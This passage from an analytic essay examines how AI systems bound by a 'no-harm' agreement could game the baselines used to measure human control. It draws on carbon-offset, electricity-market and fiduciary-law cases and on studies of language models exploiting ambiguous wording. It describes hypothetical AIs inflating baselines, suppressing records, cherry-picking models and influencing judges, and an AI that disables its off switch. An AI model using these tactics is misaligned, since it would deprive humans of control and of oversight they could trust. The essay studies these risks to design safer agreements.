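Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, found that all the Russian projects that destroyed the industrial gases HFC-23 and SF6 raised their waste to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits by producing more of it. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reported that three large projects had removed safeguards from their own documents in 2011. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found a similar pattern at plants in developing countries, which earned credits under a separate part of the treaty. These plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits.

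*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) examined the scheme that covered the Russian plants and concluded that about three-quarters of its credits probably represented no additional reduction in emissions. Of the six largest project types it assessed in detail, only one, which cut nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants, had high environmental integrity overall.

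An AI system that gets credit for protecting humans from a danger has the same incentive as the gas plants to increase that danger. For example, A could sell B the chips that make B's threat credible, then claim credit for every unit of control B didn't take.

### Bargaining rules that give threats no weight

Some bargaining theorists have looked for rules under which threats don't pay. In a simple case, only B can act, and humans can only compensate it. B receives what it would get by doing whatever is best for itself without a deal, and humans receive the rest of the largest total the two could achieve together:

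B's share = max u_B

humans' share = max(u_H + u_B) − max u_B

Here u is a side's payoff. B's best option without a deal brings it 10 units, so the deal gives B slightly more than 10, to make it worth accepting, and humans get about 70. B's option of cutting humans to 5 has no effect, because taking it would leave B worse off. When both sides can act, a fuller version of the rule averages over which side moves first.

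This rule removes any reward for pure spite, but it credits a party with everything it has the power to take for its own use. If B could take 50 of the 80 units for itself, the rule would give it 50 and leave humans 30. A's and B's expansions are of this kind, since each system gains by expanding. The rule also fails to stop threats that would slightly benefit the threatener if carried out. If B finds a project that is worth 10 to it and leaves humans 100 worse off, humans have to give it 10 to drop the project, so B has a reason to look for such projects.

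Humans might also do badly under the rule if they bargain too late. Suppose a baker spends $1 on ingredients and bakes a loaf that he will throw away unless one particular customer buys it. The rule gives him about a cent, because he has no better use for the loaf. If he had called the customer before baking, he could have asked for $1.01. People who negotiate with AI systems after building them would likewise have already incurred most of their costs. And where the parties can't compensate one another in a common currency, which seems likely for control, the rule may allow several outcomes, and they would have to bargain over which to choose.

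Yudkowsky has suggested that when agents disagree about what is fair, each should stop the other from getting more than it thinks is fair. If humans think that 100 units of benefit each is fair, they might accept a deal that gives them 98 and B 99, but refuse one that gives them 98 and B 102. B then gains nothing by holding out for more. If the two sides have different ideas of fairness, both lose a little. The tactic works only if humans are able to refuse, and it fails if B can get the better terms from another government.

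### Behaving worse during the reference period

When a baseline is based on past behaviour, a party has a reason to behave badly during the measurement period. Electricity markets provide unusually clear cases because meters record power use hour by hour. Grid operators pay some large customers to use less power when demand is high, and measure the reduction against each customer's usual use.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine with its own generators, joined such a scheme in July 2007. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which polices manipulation of US electricity markets, later fined it. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) sets out how the mill earned its payments:

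1. The grid operator calculated a new customer's baseline from its first five business days.
2. On those days, the mill turned one generator down by about 3 megawatts shortly before 7 a.m. and bought the missing power from the grid until 6 p.m. Its purchases rose from about 16 megawatts to 19, at an extra cost of roughly $10,000.
3. The mill then went back to its normal routine and offered a reduction on almost every working day, nearly always at the lowest permitted price, so the operator nearly always accepted.
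4. The operator left days with accepted offers out of its updates to the baseline. The inflated figure therefore fell only from 19.39 megawatts to 17.73 in about six months.

The mill received $379,016, about 38 times what the five days had cost it. FERC found that the mill had never increased its own generation or cut its consumption to provide the service, and ordered it to repay the money and pay a $5 million penalty. A second Maine mill, Rumford Paper, settled a similar case in which, according to FERC (2013), New England's electricity consumers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never occurred. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) lists further penalties of $7.5 million for a consulting firm and $1.25 million for its managing member, Richard Silkman. Lincoln, Silkman and the firm asked a federal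 court to dismiss FERC's petitions to enforce the penalties (Judge Woodlock's opinion in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Silkman*).

As early as January 2008, the operator proposed raising the minimum price so that fewer offers would be accepted and baselines would update more often. This would close the gap the mill had used, but a later case shows that a baseline can update regularly and still be easy to inflate. Linde, an industrial gas company, runs a plant in Indiana that can draw up to 330 megawatts. Its grid operator calculated the baseline from certain days in the previous 45, normally ignoring days with accepted offers. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) records that Linde worked out the best schedule for this rule, in which seven days of high consumption would set the baseline for the next 38. From 2020 it also ran some equipment solely to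 use more electricity, and released the gases it had distilled back into the air.

Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, but neither admitted nor denied a violation. It could point out that it had used the operator's default formula, but FERC's enforcement staff relied on a broader duty in the market's rules, which requires a seller to respond when the operator accepts its offer. Linde had fixed its schedule beforehand and kept to it, so it hadn't reduced its consumption below what it would otherwise have been. The formula was supposed to avoid arguments about what Linde would otherwise have done, but the regulator had to answer that question to show that the formula had failed. It could do so because it knew what Linde had planned. A judge applying a no-harm term would need similar access to an AI system's plans.

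Suppose the term takes as its baseline the average level of human control in the month before signing. A and B know the date, so they take 20 units from humans for that month, and the baseline falls from 60 to 40. After signing, they give 10 back. Humans now have 50 units, so the two systems appear to have made humans better off by 10. With a reference period of five years, taking 20 units for one month would lower the average by only a third of a unit, so the systems would have to keep the units for much longer to get the same result. But a party whose power was growing throughout those five years would lower the average without any special effort.

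The refrigerant plants also had a reference period, from 2001 to 2004, and some increased production during it. Carbon Pulse describes a study by the research institute RFF, which found that these plants received too many credits but others received too few, so the errors may have roughly cancelled out. That is a fair defence of a scheme meant to reduce total global emissions, since the gas has the same effect wherever it is emitted, but it would be a poor one for a no-harm term, because people in one country gain nothing when a judge overestimates what people in another were owed.

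### Biasing the forecast

Projects that protect tropical forests sell carbon credits for trees that loggers and farmers would otherwise have cleared. Before a project begins, its developers forecast how much forest would disappear without it. If they forecast a loss of 1,000 hectares and only 600 disappear, they can sell credits for 400. But if similar unprotected forest nearby lost the equivalent of 640 hectares, the project saved only 40.

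Researchers have made this comparison using synthetic controls. They combine several unprotected areas into a weighted average that resembles the project area before the project began, then measure how much forest that average loses once the project starts. In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, West, Börner and colleagues concluded that the projects they studied had claimed too much. West and others then studied 26 sites in Southeast Asia, Africa and South America. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (2023), they found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports the researchers' estimate that only 5.4 million of 89 million credits, or about 6%, would correspond to real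 reductions.

These errors can occur without fraud. West told the Bulletin that most projects extrapolate from past deforestation in their region, and that even the companies trading the credits may trust the certifiers. A developer whose honest forecast happens to be too high will sell more credits than one whose forecast is accurate, and so is more likely to stay in business. A scheme can therefore fill up with biased forecasts even if nobody intends the bias.

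The scheme's defenders dispute the evidence. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* points out that Verra's register held 93 projects, while the study claimed to cover 26 and left out two of those. Permian Global's *Response to West et al. (2023)* adds that the study considered only one type of project, leaving out those that prevent planned clearances or improve forest management. A synthetic control is also an estimate that depends on which areas someone chooses to include. The objection about sample size is weaker now that Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, have applied the same general method to 52 projects in 12 countries. They found some real benefit as well as too many credits. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports a warning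 from two other scientists, Julia Jones and Simon Lewis, that harsh verdicts could also reduce funding for forests, because companies may stop buying credits if they expect accusations of greenwashing.

A party to a no-harm term could bias a forecast while using only accurate data. Suppose human control fell from 70 units to 60 in the two years before signing, and stands at 20 ten years after. Without the party's actions, it might have kept falling by 5 units a year and reached 10, or kept falling by the same proportion and reached about 28. If the early fall was a temporary disruption, it might have stayed at 60. The party has therefore left humans 10 units better off by the first forecast, about 8 worse off by the second, and 40 worse off by the third. It will argue for the first, and nothing in the record from before signing can prove that forecast wrong.

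West and his colleagues could test the developers' forecasts by comparing protected tropical forests with unprotected ones. A judge could test A's forecast this way only for local effects, because an effect on all of humanity leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

### Controlling the model or the data

Outsiders can check a forecast for bias if they can see how the forecaster made it. In the 2023 forest study, only 18 of the 26 sites had enough published information about their baselines for the main comparison, according to Mongabay. Researchers could still measure the forest at the other eight, but they couldn't properly compare it with what the developers had predicted.

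An AI system that runs a country's tax office, hospitals and power grid would hold most of the data a judge needed to assess harm. Without falsifying anything, it could stop collecting figures on how often officials overrule it, on the grounds that the survey is expensive. If officials overruled it less often over the next few years, there would be no record of the decline.

A could also choose among models that were all built honestly. Suppose ten careful modelling teams estimate how much control humans would have if A had refrained, and get 15, 22, 28, 30, 33, 35, 38, 41, 46 and 52 units. Humans now have 20 units, so the median estimate of 34 implies a loss of 14. If A decides which model the judge uses, it can pick the one that gives 15 and show no loss at all. Anybody who examines that model will find competent work. The bias comes from the selection, and a judge who never sees the other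 nine estimates can't detect it.

The three large Russian gas projects did something comparable when they removed the safeguards from their own documents. They could partly edit the rules under which they earned credits. Carbon Pulse quotes a recommendation, first made to governments in 2011, to run the whole scheme under international oversight. The equivalent for an agreement among AI systems would be a model and records that no party could change alone. But if humans can't understand the model, they will depend on rival AI systems to notice tampering, and those systems may prefer the same low baseline.

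### Do language models exploit ambiguous wording?

A party has less need to manipulate anything if the agreement's wording already allows a convenient reading. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether language models look for such readings. In their first experiment, they told a model to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, generally regardless of how many objects it had or what they were worth. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly. When the researchers separately asked both models how many objects the user wanted, they always answered more than one.

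The second experiment used rules whose structure could be read in two ways. In one card game, a card that is "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'" earns 10 points, and any other card earns 90. A black heart with an H on it earns 10 points if the letter is enough by itself, but 90 if the card must also be a diamond. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out both readings and claimed 90. The researchers also ran every case with the two payoffs swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would score about average. The stronger models tended to score above average, which means they changed their reading to suit the payoff. Claude did this more than any other commercial model, but even it was far from consistent. When a rule had only one reading, the larger models nearly always followed it.

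A similar test with tax law is harder to interpret. The models again tended to choose the reading with the lower tax, but many also predicted that the government would want the taxpayer to pay less, sometimes because high rates might reduce revenue. A model that predicts this isn't clearly acting against the government's wishes.

A third experiment used 36 stories written for research on people. The models that had exploited the word "some" also tended to choose the loophole in these stories, such as putting a single sheet in the printer when asked for "some paper". People are more careful with a boss than with an equal, but the models showed no consistent difference between the two.

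These results are relevant to a no-harm term because the models, like a party to an agreement, had a goal of their own and a duty to comply with someone else's words. "Worse off" with no stated baseline is at least as ambiguous as "some". But the researchers supplied the goal, so a model that keeps 99 of its 100 rings is also obeying an instruction to keep as many as it can. The experiments show that some models can find and use a loophole when a prompt rewards it, but they do not show whether a system would do so for reasons of its own. Each trial was a single exchange in English, with no penalty for annoying the user. Choi and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

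The results also don't support a simple forecast. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Within some model families, the larger versions exploited loopholes more. However, the models trained to reason at length, which came from the DeepSeek-R1 family, generally didn't exploit them. Later systems may be better both at finding loopholes and at respecting what people meant.

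Researchers could use the card-game design to test directly whether a model picks the baseline that favours it. They could describe a system's conduct to a model, make the model responsible for that conduct, and ask it whether the conduct had left people "no worse off". They could then change the figures so that a different baseline favoured the model, and see whether its reading of the phrase changed too.

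## Terms that rely less on a disputed counterfactual

A party can exploit a flexible baseline only if the judge has to ask what would otherwise have happened. Some clauses avoid that question or make less depend on the answer. Several have long been used in company law or trade law.

### A floor on human control

The parties are in breach whenever human control falls below the floor, the minimum that humans must always have.

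In the example of systems A and B, human control fell from 60 units to 20. If the agreement sets a floor of 40, the parties have breached it by 20 units, even if A proves that B would have left humans with 15. They would have complied with a floor of 20.

Since there is no accepted unit of control, drafters might prefer a list of powers that humans must always have, such as vetoing a new data centre or revoking a system's authority over a hospital. People can test these powers by using them. For example, officials could take back control of the hospital for a week each year. If nobody could still run it, they would find out while there was time to train someone.

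Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a numerical measure instead. A person's power W depends on how many different goals she could reach if she wanted to:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

Here g is a possible goal, and V(g) is roughly the probability that she would reach it if she tried. The sum runs over all the goals she might have, so nobody has to know which one she has. The result is measured in bits. Someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If officials carry out her choice only half the time, and otherwise none of the eight outcomes happens, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2 and she has 1 bit.

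This is still a counterfactual, but it concerns what people could do now, so the judge doesn't have to imagine a history in which A behaved differently.

To combine many people's power into one score, Heitzig and Potham add up −2^(−ξW) for each person, where W is that person's power in bits. The parameter ξ determines how strongly the score protects those with the least power. If ξ is 1, a person with one bit (a single yes-or-no choice) contributes −0.5, and a person with no choice contributes −1. Taking away someone's last choice therefore lowers the score by 0.5. Giving one other person more power can't make up for this if that person already has at least one bit, because their contribution can only rise by less than 0.5.

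Gains to two other people could make up for this loss, though. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that extra power for k other people who have one bit each can't compensate for the loss if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person's last choice against any gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

Somebody has to choose that number, along with others that set how much weight to give the distant future and unreliable choices. A system that wanted more control would argue for a low ξ and a low floor. The parties can at least settle these numbers before signing, whereas they would argue about a counterfactual after the damage. But if humans are already weak when they sign, they will probably get a low floor.

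Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could be constrained never to let long-term human power fall below its starting level. They warn that this constraint might be impossible to satisfy. An earthquake could reduce human power below that level even if no party had done anything wrong.

They mainly study an AI that tries to increase the score and usually chooses the action that increases it most. In their 2025 experiment, a robot shared a small gridworld with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. The test had no second robot that might have opened the door first or locked another door.

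Their simple model of off switches in the 2026 paper is less reassuring. In it, the AI usually disables a button that would destroy it, because humans would permanently lose its help. It leaves a pause button working unless people depend on it too heavily or it expects them to press either button too often. So an AI could increase its estimate of human power by removing people's ability to switch it off, which might be the power they most want to keep. A floor should therefore separately list the power to switch a system off. The estimate also comes from the AI's own model of the world, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge could lead to "wishful thinking".

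Even a well-chosen floor permits every loss above it, as a default utility does, so drafters would need another test for those losses.

### What humans are entitled to

The judge could instead compare the humans' condition with what they are entitled to. Nozick's slave is entitled not to be beaten, so the owner does not benefit him by going a day without beating him. If humans are entitled to 60 units of control, A and B have deprived them of 40, and A owed them the same whatever B would have taken. An entitlement also need not decline as people get used to having less, and it can protect people who would never have been born without AI.

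However, the parties would still have to agree on the entitlement. Suppose they accept that humans held 60 units at signing, sold 25 of them freely and now have 20. Different theories of entitlement give very different losses:

| What humans are entitled to | Units | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything they held and didn't freely sell | 35 | 15 |
| A bare majority in whatever governs them | 51 | 31 |
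| What they held at signing, which no sale can reduce | 60 | 40 |
| All control, unless every human agrees to share it | 100 | 80 |

The last row resembles Cohen's case of land that everyone owns jointly. A would defend the first row, and the humans' representative might defend any of the others. Even if they agreed about every event of the previous ten years, they could still disagree by 65 units.

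It might be easier to agree on a short list of personal rights. Heitzig and Potham justify their strong protection of a person's last choice by appealing to "minimal individual rights", an idea they take from Pattanaik and Suzumura. Such a list could include the right to refuse medical treatment, leave a job and vote. But humans could keep all these rights and still lose control, for example if the parliament they elected no longer decided anything.

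### Falling below any one of several baselines

If every baseline has a loophole, the drafters could use several and find a breach whenever humans fall below any of them. The judge then compares human control with the highest baseline:

loss = max{0, max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ) − C}

Each numbered C is human control under one baseline, and the plain C is actual control. Suppose the listed baselines are the condition at signing (60 units), the plausible alternative (15) and joint compliance (60). If humans actually have 20 units, the loss is 40, measured from 60. A can still show that B would have expanded, but that affects only the figure for the plausible alternative.

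The rule catches the loss of control at the cost of forbidding a great deal of harmless change:

| Harmless change | Baseline that humans fall below |
|---|---|
| Voters let A run a hospital, and can dismiss it at any time | Control at signing |
| A drought cuts the valley's harvest, though A diverts no water | Last year's harvest |
| A closes a translation service that hardly anyone uses | Welfare if A had kept it open |
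| A runs a railway that a state company would otherwise have run | Control without AI |

Suppose the drafters list four baselines, and each wrongly counts one harmless change in ten as harmful. If the errors are independent, about 34% of harmless changes (1 − 0.9⁴) will count as harmful under at least one baseline.

A rule that prohibits so much gives power to whoever decides which breaches to pursue. B could ignore A's breaches for years and then bring a hundred complaints when the two fell out over something else.

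Requiring human control to fall below at least two of the four baselines would cut false alarms to about 5% on the same assumptions. It would still catch A, since human control fell below three of the four in the original example. But real errors wouldn't be independent. In the example, the baselines at signing and under joint compliance are both 60, and a mistake in measuring control at signing would probably affect both.

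### Giving up the gains

Other clauses could depend on what the AI systems gained instead of what humans lost. English law takes this approach with fiduciaries, people such as trustees and company directors who have undertaken to act loyally for someone else. A fiduciary must hand over any profit he makes from the position unless the person he acts for gave fully informed consent to his keeping it. This applies even if that person lost nothing.

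The classic case is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The child would not have got the lease anyway, but the court still made the trustee give up the benefit. It recognised that this might seem hard on "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", but reasoned that few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could keep them after a landlord's refusal.

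In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), lawyers asked the UK Supreme Court to introduce a counterfactual test. When the Georgian businessman Arkadi Patarkatsishvili died in 2008, his assets were scattered around the world and often hidden. A company started recovering them for his family. Three men who worked on the project disparaged the company and its owner to the family, resigned in bad faith, and took over the work for themselves. They made a net profit of $179 million. The trial judge let them keep 25% of it for their work and skill and ordered them to pay the rest, about $134 million, plus interest.

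The fiduciaries argued that a court should ask whether they would have made the same profit without breaching their duty. They said courts construct such counterfactuals every day when calculating losses from accidents and broken contracts. All seven justices dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, writing for a majority of four, said the law has always treated these "what if" questions as irrelevant speculation when a fiduciary has to give up a profit. The duty to give up profits exists to deter disloyalty, and it would deter less if fiduciaries could hope to escape it.

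The other three justices gave different reasons. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lord Leggatt thought that a "but for" test was already part of showing that a breach caused a profit, and that the men failed it. Lord Burrows would not let a wrongdoer rely on profits he could have made lawfully. Lady Rose thought that such a large change was a matter for Parliament. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, notes that the men would have had to pay under either test, because the trial judge had found that they would not have made the profits without their breaches. The result therefore didn't depend on excluding the counterfactual, though the case is still strong authority for doing so.

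The rule would deal neatly with A's excuse. A and B would each return the 20 units they gained, and humans would be back at 60, whatever either system would have done if the other had refrained. But the effect on their incentives is weaker than Lord Briggs's reasoning suggests. With the payoffs used earlier for the choice between refraining and expanding, A would end up with the following:

| B's choice | A's choice | A's control before repayment | If A returns every gain | If A keeps 25% of its gain |
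|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | Refrain | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Refrain | Expand | 70 | 20 | 32.5 |
| Expand | Refrain | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Expand | Expand | 40 | 20 | 25 |

If A only has to return its gains, it never does worse by expanding, and it does better on average if there is any chance that nobody will collect. A human fiduciary in the same position also risks her reputation and legal costs, but an AI system might not, so the agreement would need a penalty on top of repayment.

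If a party in breach can keep part of its profits as an allowance for skill, expansion remains profitable even when someone always claims the rest. *Accounting for Profits* criticises the courts for giving little guidance on when to grant this allowance, and reports Lord Burrows's view that a deliberate wrongdoer should not ordinarily receive it. Drafters who borrow the rule should probably exclude the allowance for deliberate breaches.

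A judge would also have to decide which gains came from the AI system's position. No5's *Case Digest April 2025 No. 8* (2025), from a set of barristers' chambers, quotes Lord Briggs's test of whether the profit owed its existence "to a significant extent" to property, information or another advantage that the fiduciary had through the role. The answer is easy if A used its access to tax records to take over the tax office, but much less clear if it built a factory on the Moon with engineering learned from human textbooks. Still, the judge would be tracing what happened, which A's records might show.

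The main obstacle is that rival AI systems that sign an agreement to protect themselves from one another haven't agreed to put someone else's interests first, as fiduciaries have. Loyalty is also a far larger promise than not doing harm. A more realistic version would cover only a system's conduct while it runs something on humans' behalf, such as a hospital or a power grid, and any profits it later makes from that role. It wouldn't cover a system that destroyed human control and gained nothing by it.

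### Benefits that humans could expect

An AI system might obey every rule in an agreement and still deprive humans of what they expected to get from it. Trade negotiators anticipated a similar problem in the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under Article XXIII:1(b), a country can bring a "non-violation complaint" about a measure that breaks no rule but takes away a benefit the country expected from the deal.

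Suppose a country cuts its tariff on imported film from 20% to 5%, then gives its own film makers a new subsidy worth 15% of the price. Foreign sellers are hardly better off than before. Even if the subsidy is legal, they can argue that nobody would have made concessions in return for the tariff cut if they had expected the subsidy.

Some early complaints succeeded. *Overview of Non-Violation (GATT Art.XXIII:1(b)) Cases* lists a 1950 ruling in favour of Chile over an Australian subsidy for the fertiliser ammonium sulphate, and a 1952 ruling in favour of Norway over Germany's treatment of imported sardines. A third complaint, about German duties on starch, succeeded in effect. The countries settled all three disputes by agreement.

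The best-known later attempt failed. In 1996, as the World Trade Organization's (WTO) *Japan – Measures Affecting Consumer Photographic Film and Paper* records, the United States complained to the WTO that Japan's rules on distributing and selling film put imports at a disadvantage. It claimed that Japan had broken WTO rules and that, even if it hadn't, it had taken away benefits the United States was due. Japan replied, according to the WTO panel's report, that the burden of proof was on the complaining side. Proving that a country broke a rule has been a much safer strategy. *Why Do WTO Complaints Fail?* (2014) estimates that complainants establish at least one violation in about 90% of WTO cases, and counts the film case among only 15 failures.

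An agreement among AI systems could include a clause like Article XXIII:1(b) as a backstop. Suppose the agreement guarantees a human regulator a veto over every decision of A's energy division, and A moves the important decisions to its logistics division without ever overriding a veto. Under the clause, humans could complain that A had taken away the benefit of the veto, without proving that A had broken a specific rule.

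The humans would have to show what they could reasonably have expected at signing, and that A's reorganisation defeated it. This is easier than describing a world without the reorganisation, but it still requires evidence about causes, which A would mostly hold. A might also argue that any competent negotiator would have foreseen the move. To block this argument, the clause could define reasonable expectations by what the human negotiators could foresee, which would give A a reason to disclose its plans. Even a successful complaint might bring only compensation, since a WTO member that loses a non-violation case doesn't have to withdraw the measure, so humans who wanted their veto back would need a stronger remedy.

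### Consent in place of a baseline

The drafters could give up on measuring harm and require AI systems to get humans' agreement before taking anything from them. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, makes a broad case for this approach. It describes civilisation as a kind of superintelligence that already serves human interests fairly well, because it increasingly relies on voluntary cooperation. People deal with one another when each expects to gain by their own standards, so nobody has to settle what is good for everyone.

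The same framework could include AI systems with many different goals. The argument is that a system that seeks resources needn't be dangerous if it can acquire them only through voluntary deals. The Foresight Institute compares this to the United States Constitution, whose framers set institutions against one another because they didn't expect to find rulers with the right goals. Each participant has a reason to defend the framework as long as each is small compared with the rest. The institute accepts that this could fail if one participant became nearly as large as all the others combined, and warns that AI systems might become much better than humans at making binding commitments to one another.

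A reader of the chapter replied online that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans, which are poor at taking part in human society. Humans might end up in the same position among far more capable AI systems. Humans also make systematic mistakes, so a deal they accept may not be good for them even by their own standards. Identifying the good deals would require understanding human values very well, which is the hard problem that relying on consent was supposed to avoid.

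Consent can fail to protect control even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose humans sell A and B one unit of control at a time, and each sale raises human welfare by 5 points. After forty sales, welfare has risen from 100 to 300 and human control has fallen from 60 units to 20, the same outcome as in the running example. The eleventh sale leaves humans with less than half of all control. The people who make that sale get the same price as every other seller, but losing majority control affects every human, including those who never sold anything.

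Company law requires a vote of all the shareholders for some decisions of this kind. An agreement could similarly let individuals sell what is theirs but require a referendum before humans' total share fell below a stated level. This would restore a floor that voters could lower. A persuasive AI system would then campaign in the referendum, so drafters would also need to limit how it could campaign. The fiduciary rule's requirement of fully informed consent would be a sensible minimum. Under that rule, the person must agree to give up the profit after learning everything relevant, and merely knowing about the profit isn't enough.

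### Who has to prove what

Most of these terms leave some facts in dispute, and the AI systems will usually be better than humans at predicting and explaining those facts. Who has to prove a case can therefore matter as much as the choice of baseline.

Consider again the ten careful models that estimate how much control humans would have if A had refrained. Their answers were 15, 22, 28, 30, 33, 35, 38, 41, 46 and 52 units. The lowest level to which A could reduce human control without losing the case depends on the burden and standard of proof:

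| What the agreement requires | Lowest safe level for A |
|---|---|
| Humans must show a loss on at least nine models | 22 |
| Humans must show a loss on at least six | 33 |
| A must show no loss on at least six | 35 |
| A must show no loss on at least nine | 46 |

Switching the burden of proof from humans to A moves the limit by only 2 units if a bare majority of models is enough, but by 24 under the strict standard. A drafter who requires humans to prove harm "beyond reasonable doubt" may therefore concede more than one who accepts a poor baseline.

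There is a good argument for placing the burden of proof on the AI systems, because they hold most of the records and can choose to keep better ones. If A has to prove that it did no harm, missing data will count against it, so it will have a reason to keep recording how often officials overrule it. *Accounting for Profits* defends the strict rule for fiduciaries partly on the similar ground that they usually have more power and information than the people they serve.

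But an honest system may be unable to prove what would have happened otherwise, especially to nine models out of ten, and might then refuse to run hospitals or irrigate valleys at all. Drafters could limit the strict burden of proof to large or irreversible changes in control and use the ordinary burden elsewhere. A would still be better at persuasion, whoever had the burden. If the judge can't tell a sound model from a clever one, A may be able to satisfy any standard.

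That makes the choice of judge important. Humans might not understand the evidence, and B might want the same low baseline as A. Even a judge the parties built together could have a back door.

Humans could ask every candidate judge to file predictions about things that people can later observe, such as next year's harvest, and then appoint one with a good record. This would remove incompetent judges, but not one that predicted harvests honestly and lied only about counterfactuals, where no record could expose it. Humans might get some protection by choosing at random among several good candidates after a dispute has begun, so that A couldn't tell which judge to influence. Random choice wouldn't help if all the candidates shared an interest in giving AI systems more control.

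### Contracts that language models negotiate

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents write and follow their own agreements. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models play a two-player board game. Each player crosses a four-by-four grid of mostly red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has a few green chips for the start and goal squares. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over.

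The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. Without a contract, they broke about a third of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In the formal version, another language model turned the terms into structured data that listed who would pay for which square. Both players had to accept it, and the game then made the payments automatically. In the natural-language version, the players' conversation served as the contract. That model reread the conversation at every turn and judged whether it covered the proposed move.

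On boards where neither player could finish without the other's help, the results were:

| Type of contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| Formal | 79% |
| None | 61% |
| Natural language | 46% |

The natural-language contracts were worse than having no contract. Both they and the formal contracts covered roughly 1.3 of the 2 squares each player needed help with, but players with a formal contract went on to arrange more help during the game. Players with a natural-language contract seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as if it settled everything. They proposed half as many further deals, and they cited the contract as the reason for 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% under formal contracts.

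A vague no-harm term might do similar damage if humans relied on it and stopped negotiating other protections. But the experiment doesn't show that formal terms would define harm better. Squares on a board are easy to list, but a formal definition of human control would have to leave out much of what people care about. Wyse and colleagues expect precise contracts to work less well in volatile settings where nobody can foresee every outcome.

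Their results for unequal players are more encouraging. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, formal contracts about squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. But Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger players may have failed to work out how to use their advantage, so more capable future models might leave less for the weaker player. When the contracts concerned points instead of squares, the terms on these boards were often very unequal, and stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained 7.4 points on average.

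The experiment was small. Six models each played only against copies of themselves, mostly once per board, and all six are well behind the best systems of late 2026. One of them, Qwen-3-235B, also judged every game, including its own. Wyse and colleagues report that it judged very accurately, but it was deciding which squares a conversation covered, and neither player had a reason to corrupt the judge.

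Both players also took part in the negotiation. Under a no-harm term between A and B, humans might be less like the players than like the squares on the board, which the players divide between them. An experiment on that situation would add a third player who loses something whenever the other two cooperate. Researchers could then test whether a clause protecting that player stays in the final agreement, and whether the other two keep to it when both would gain by interpreting it loosely.
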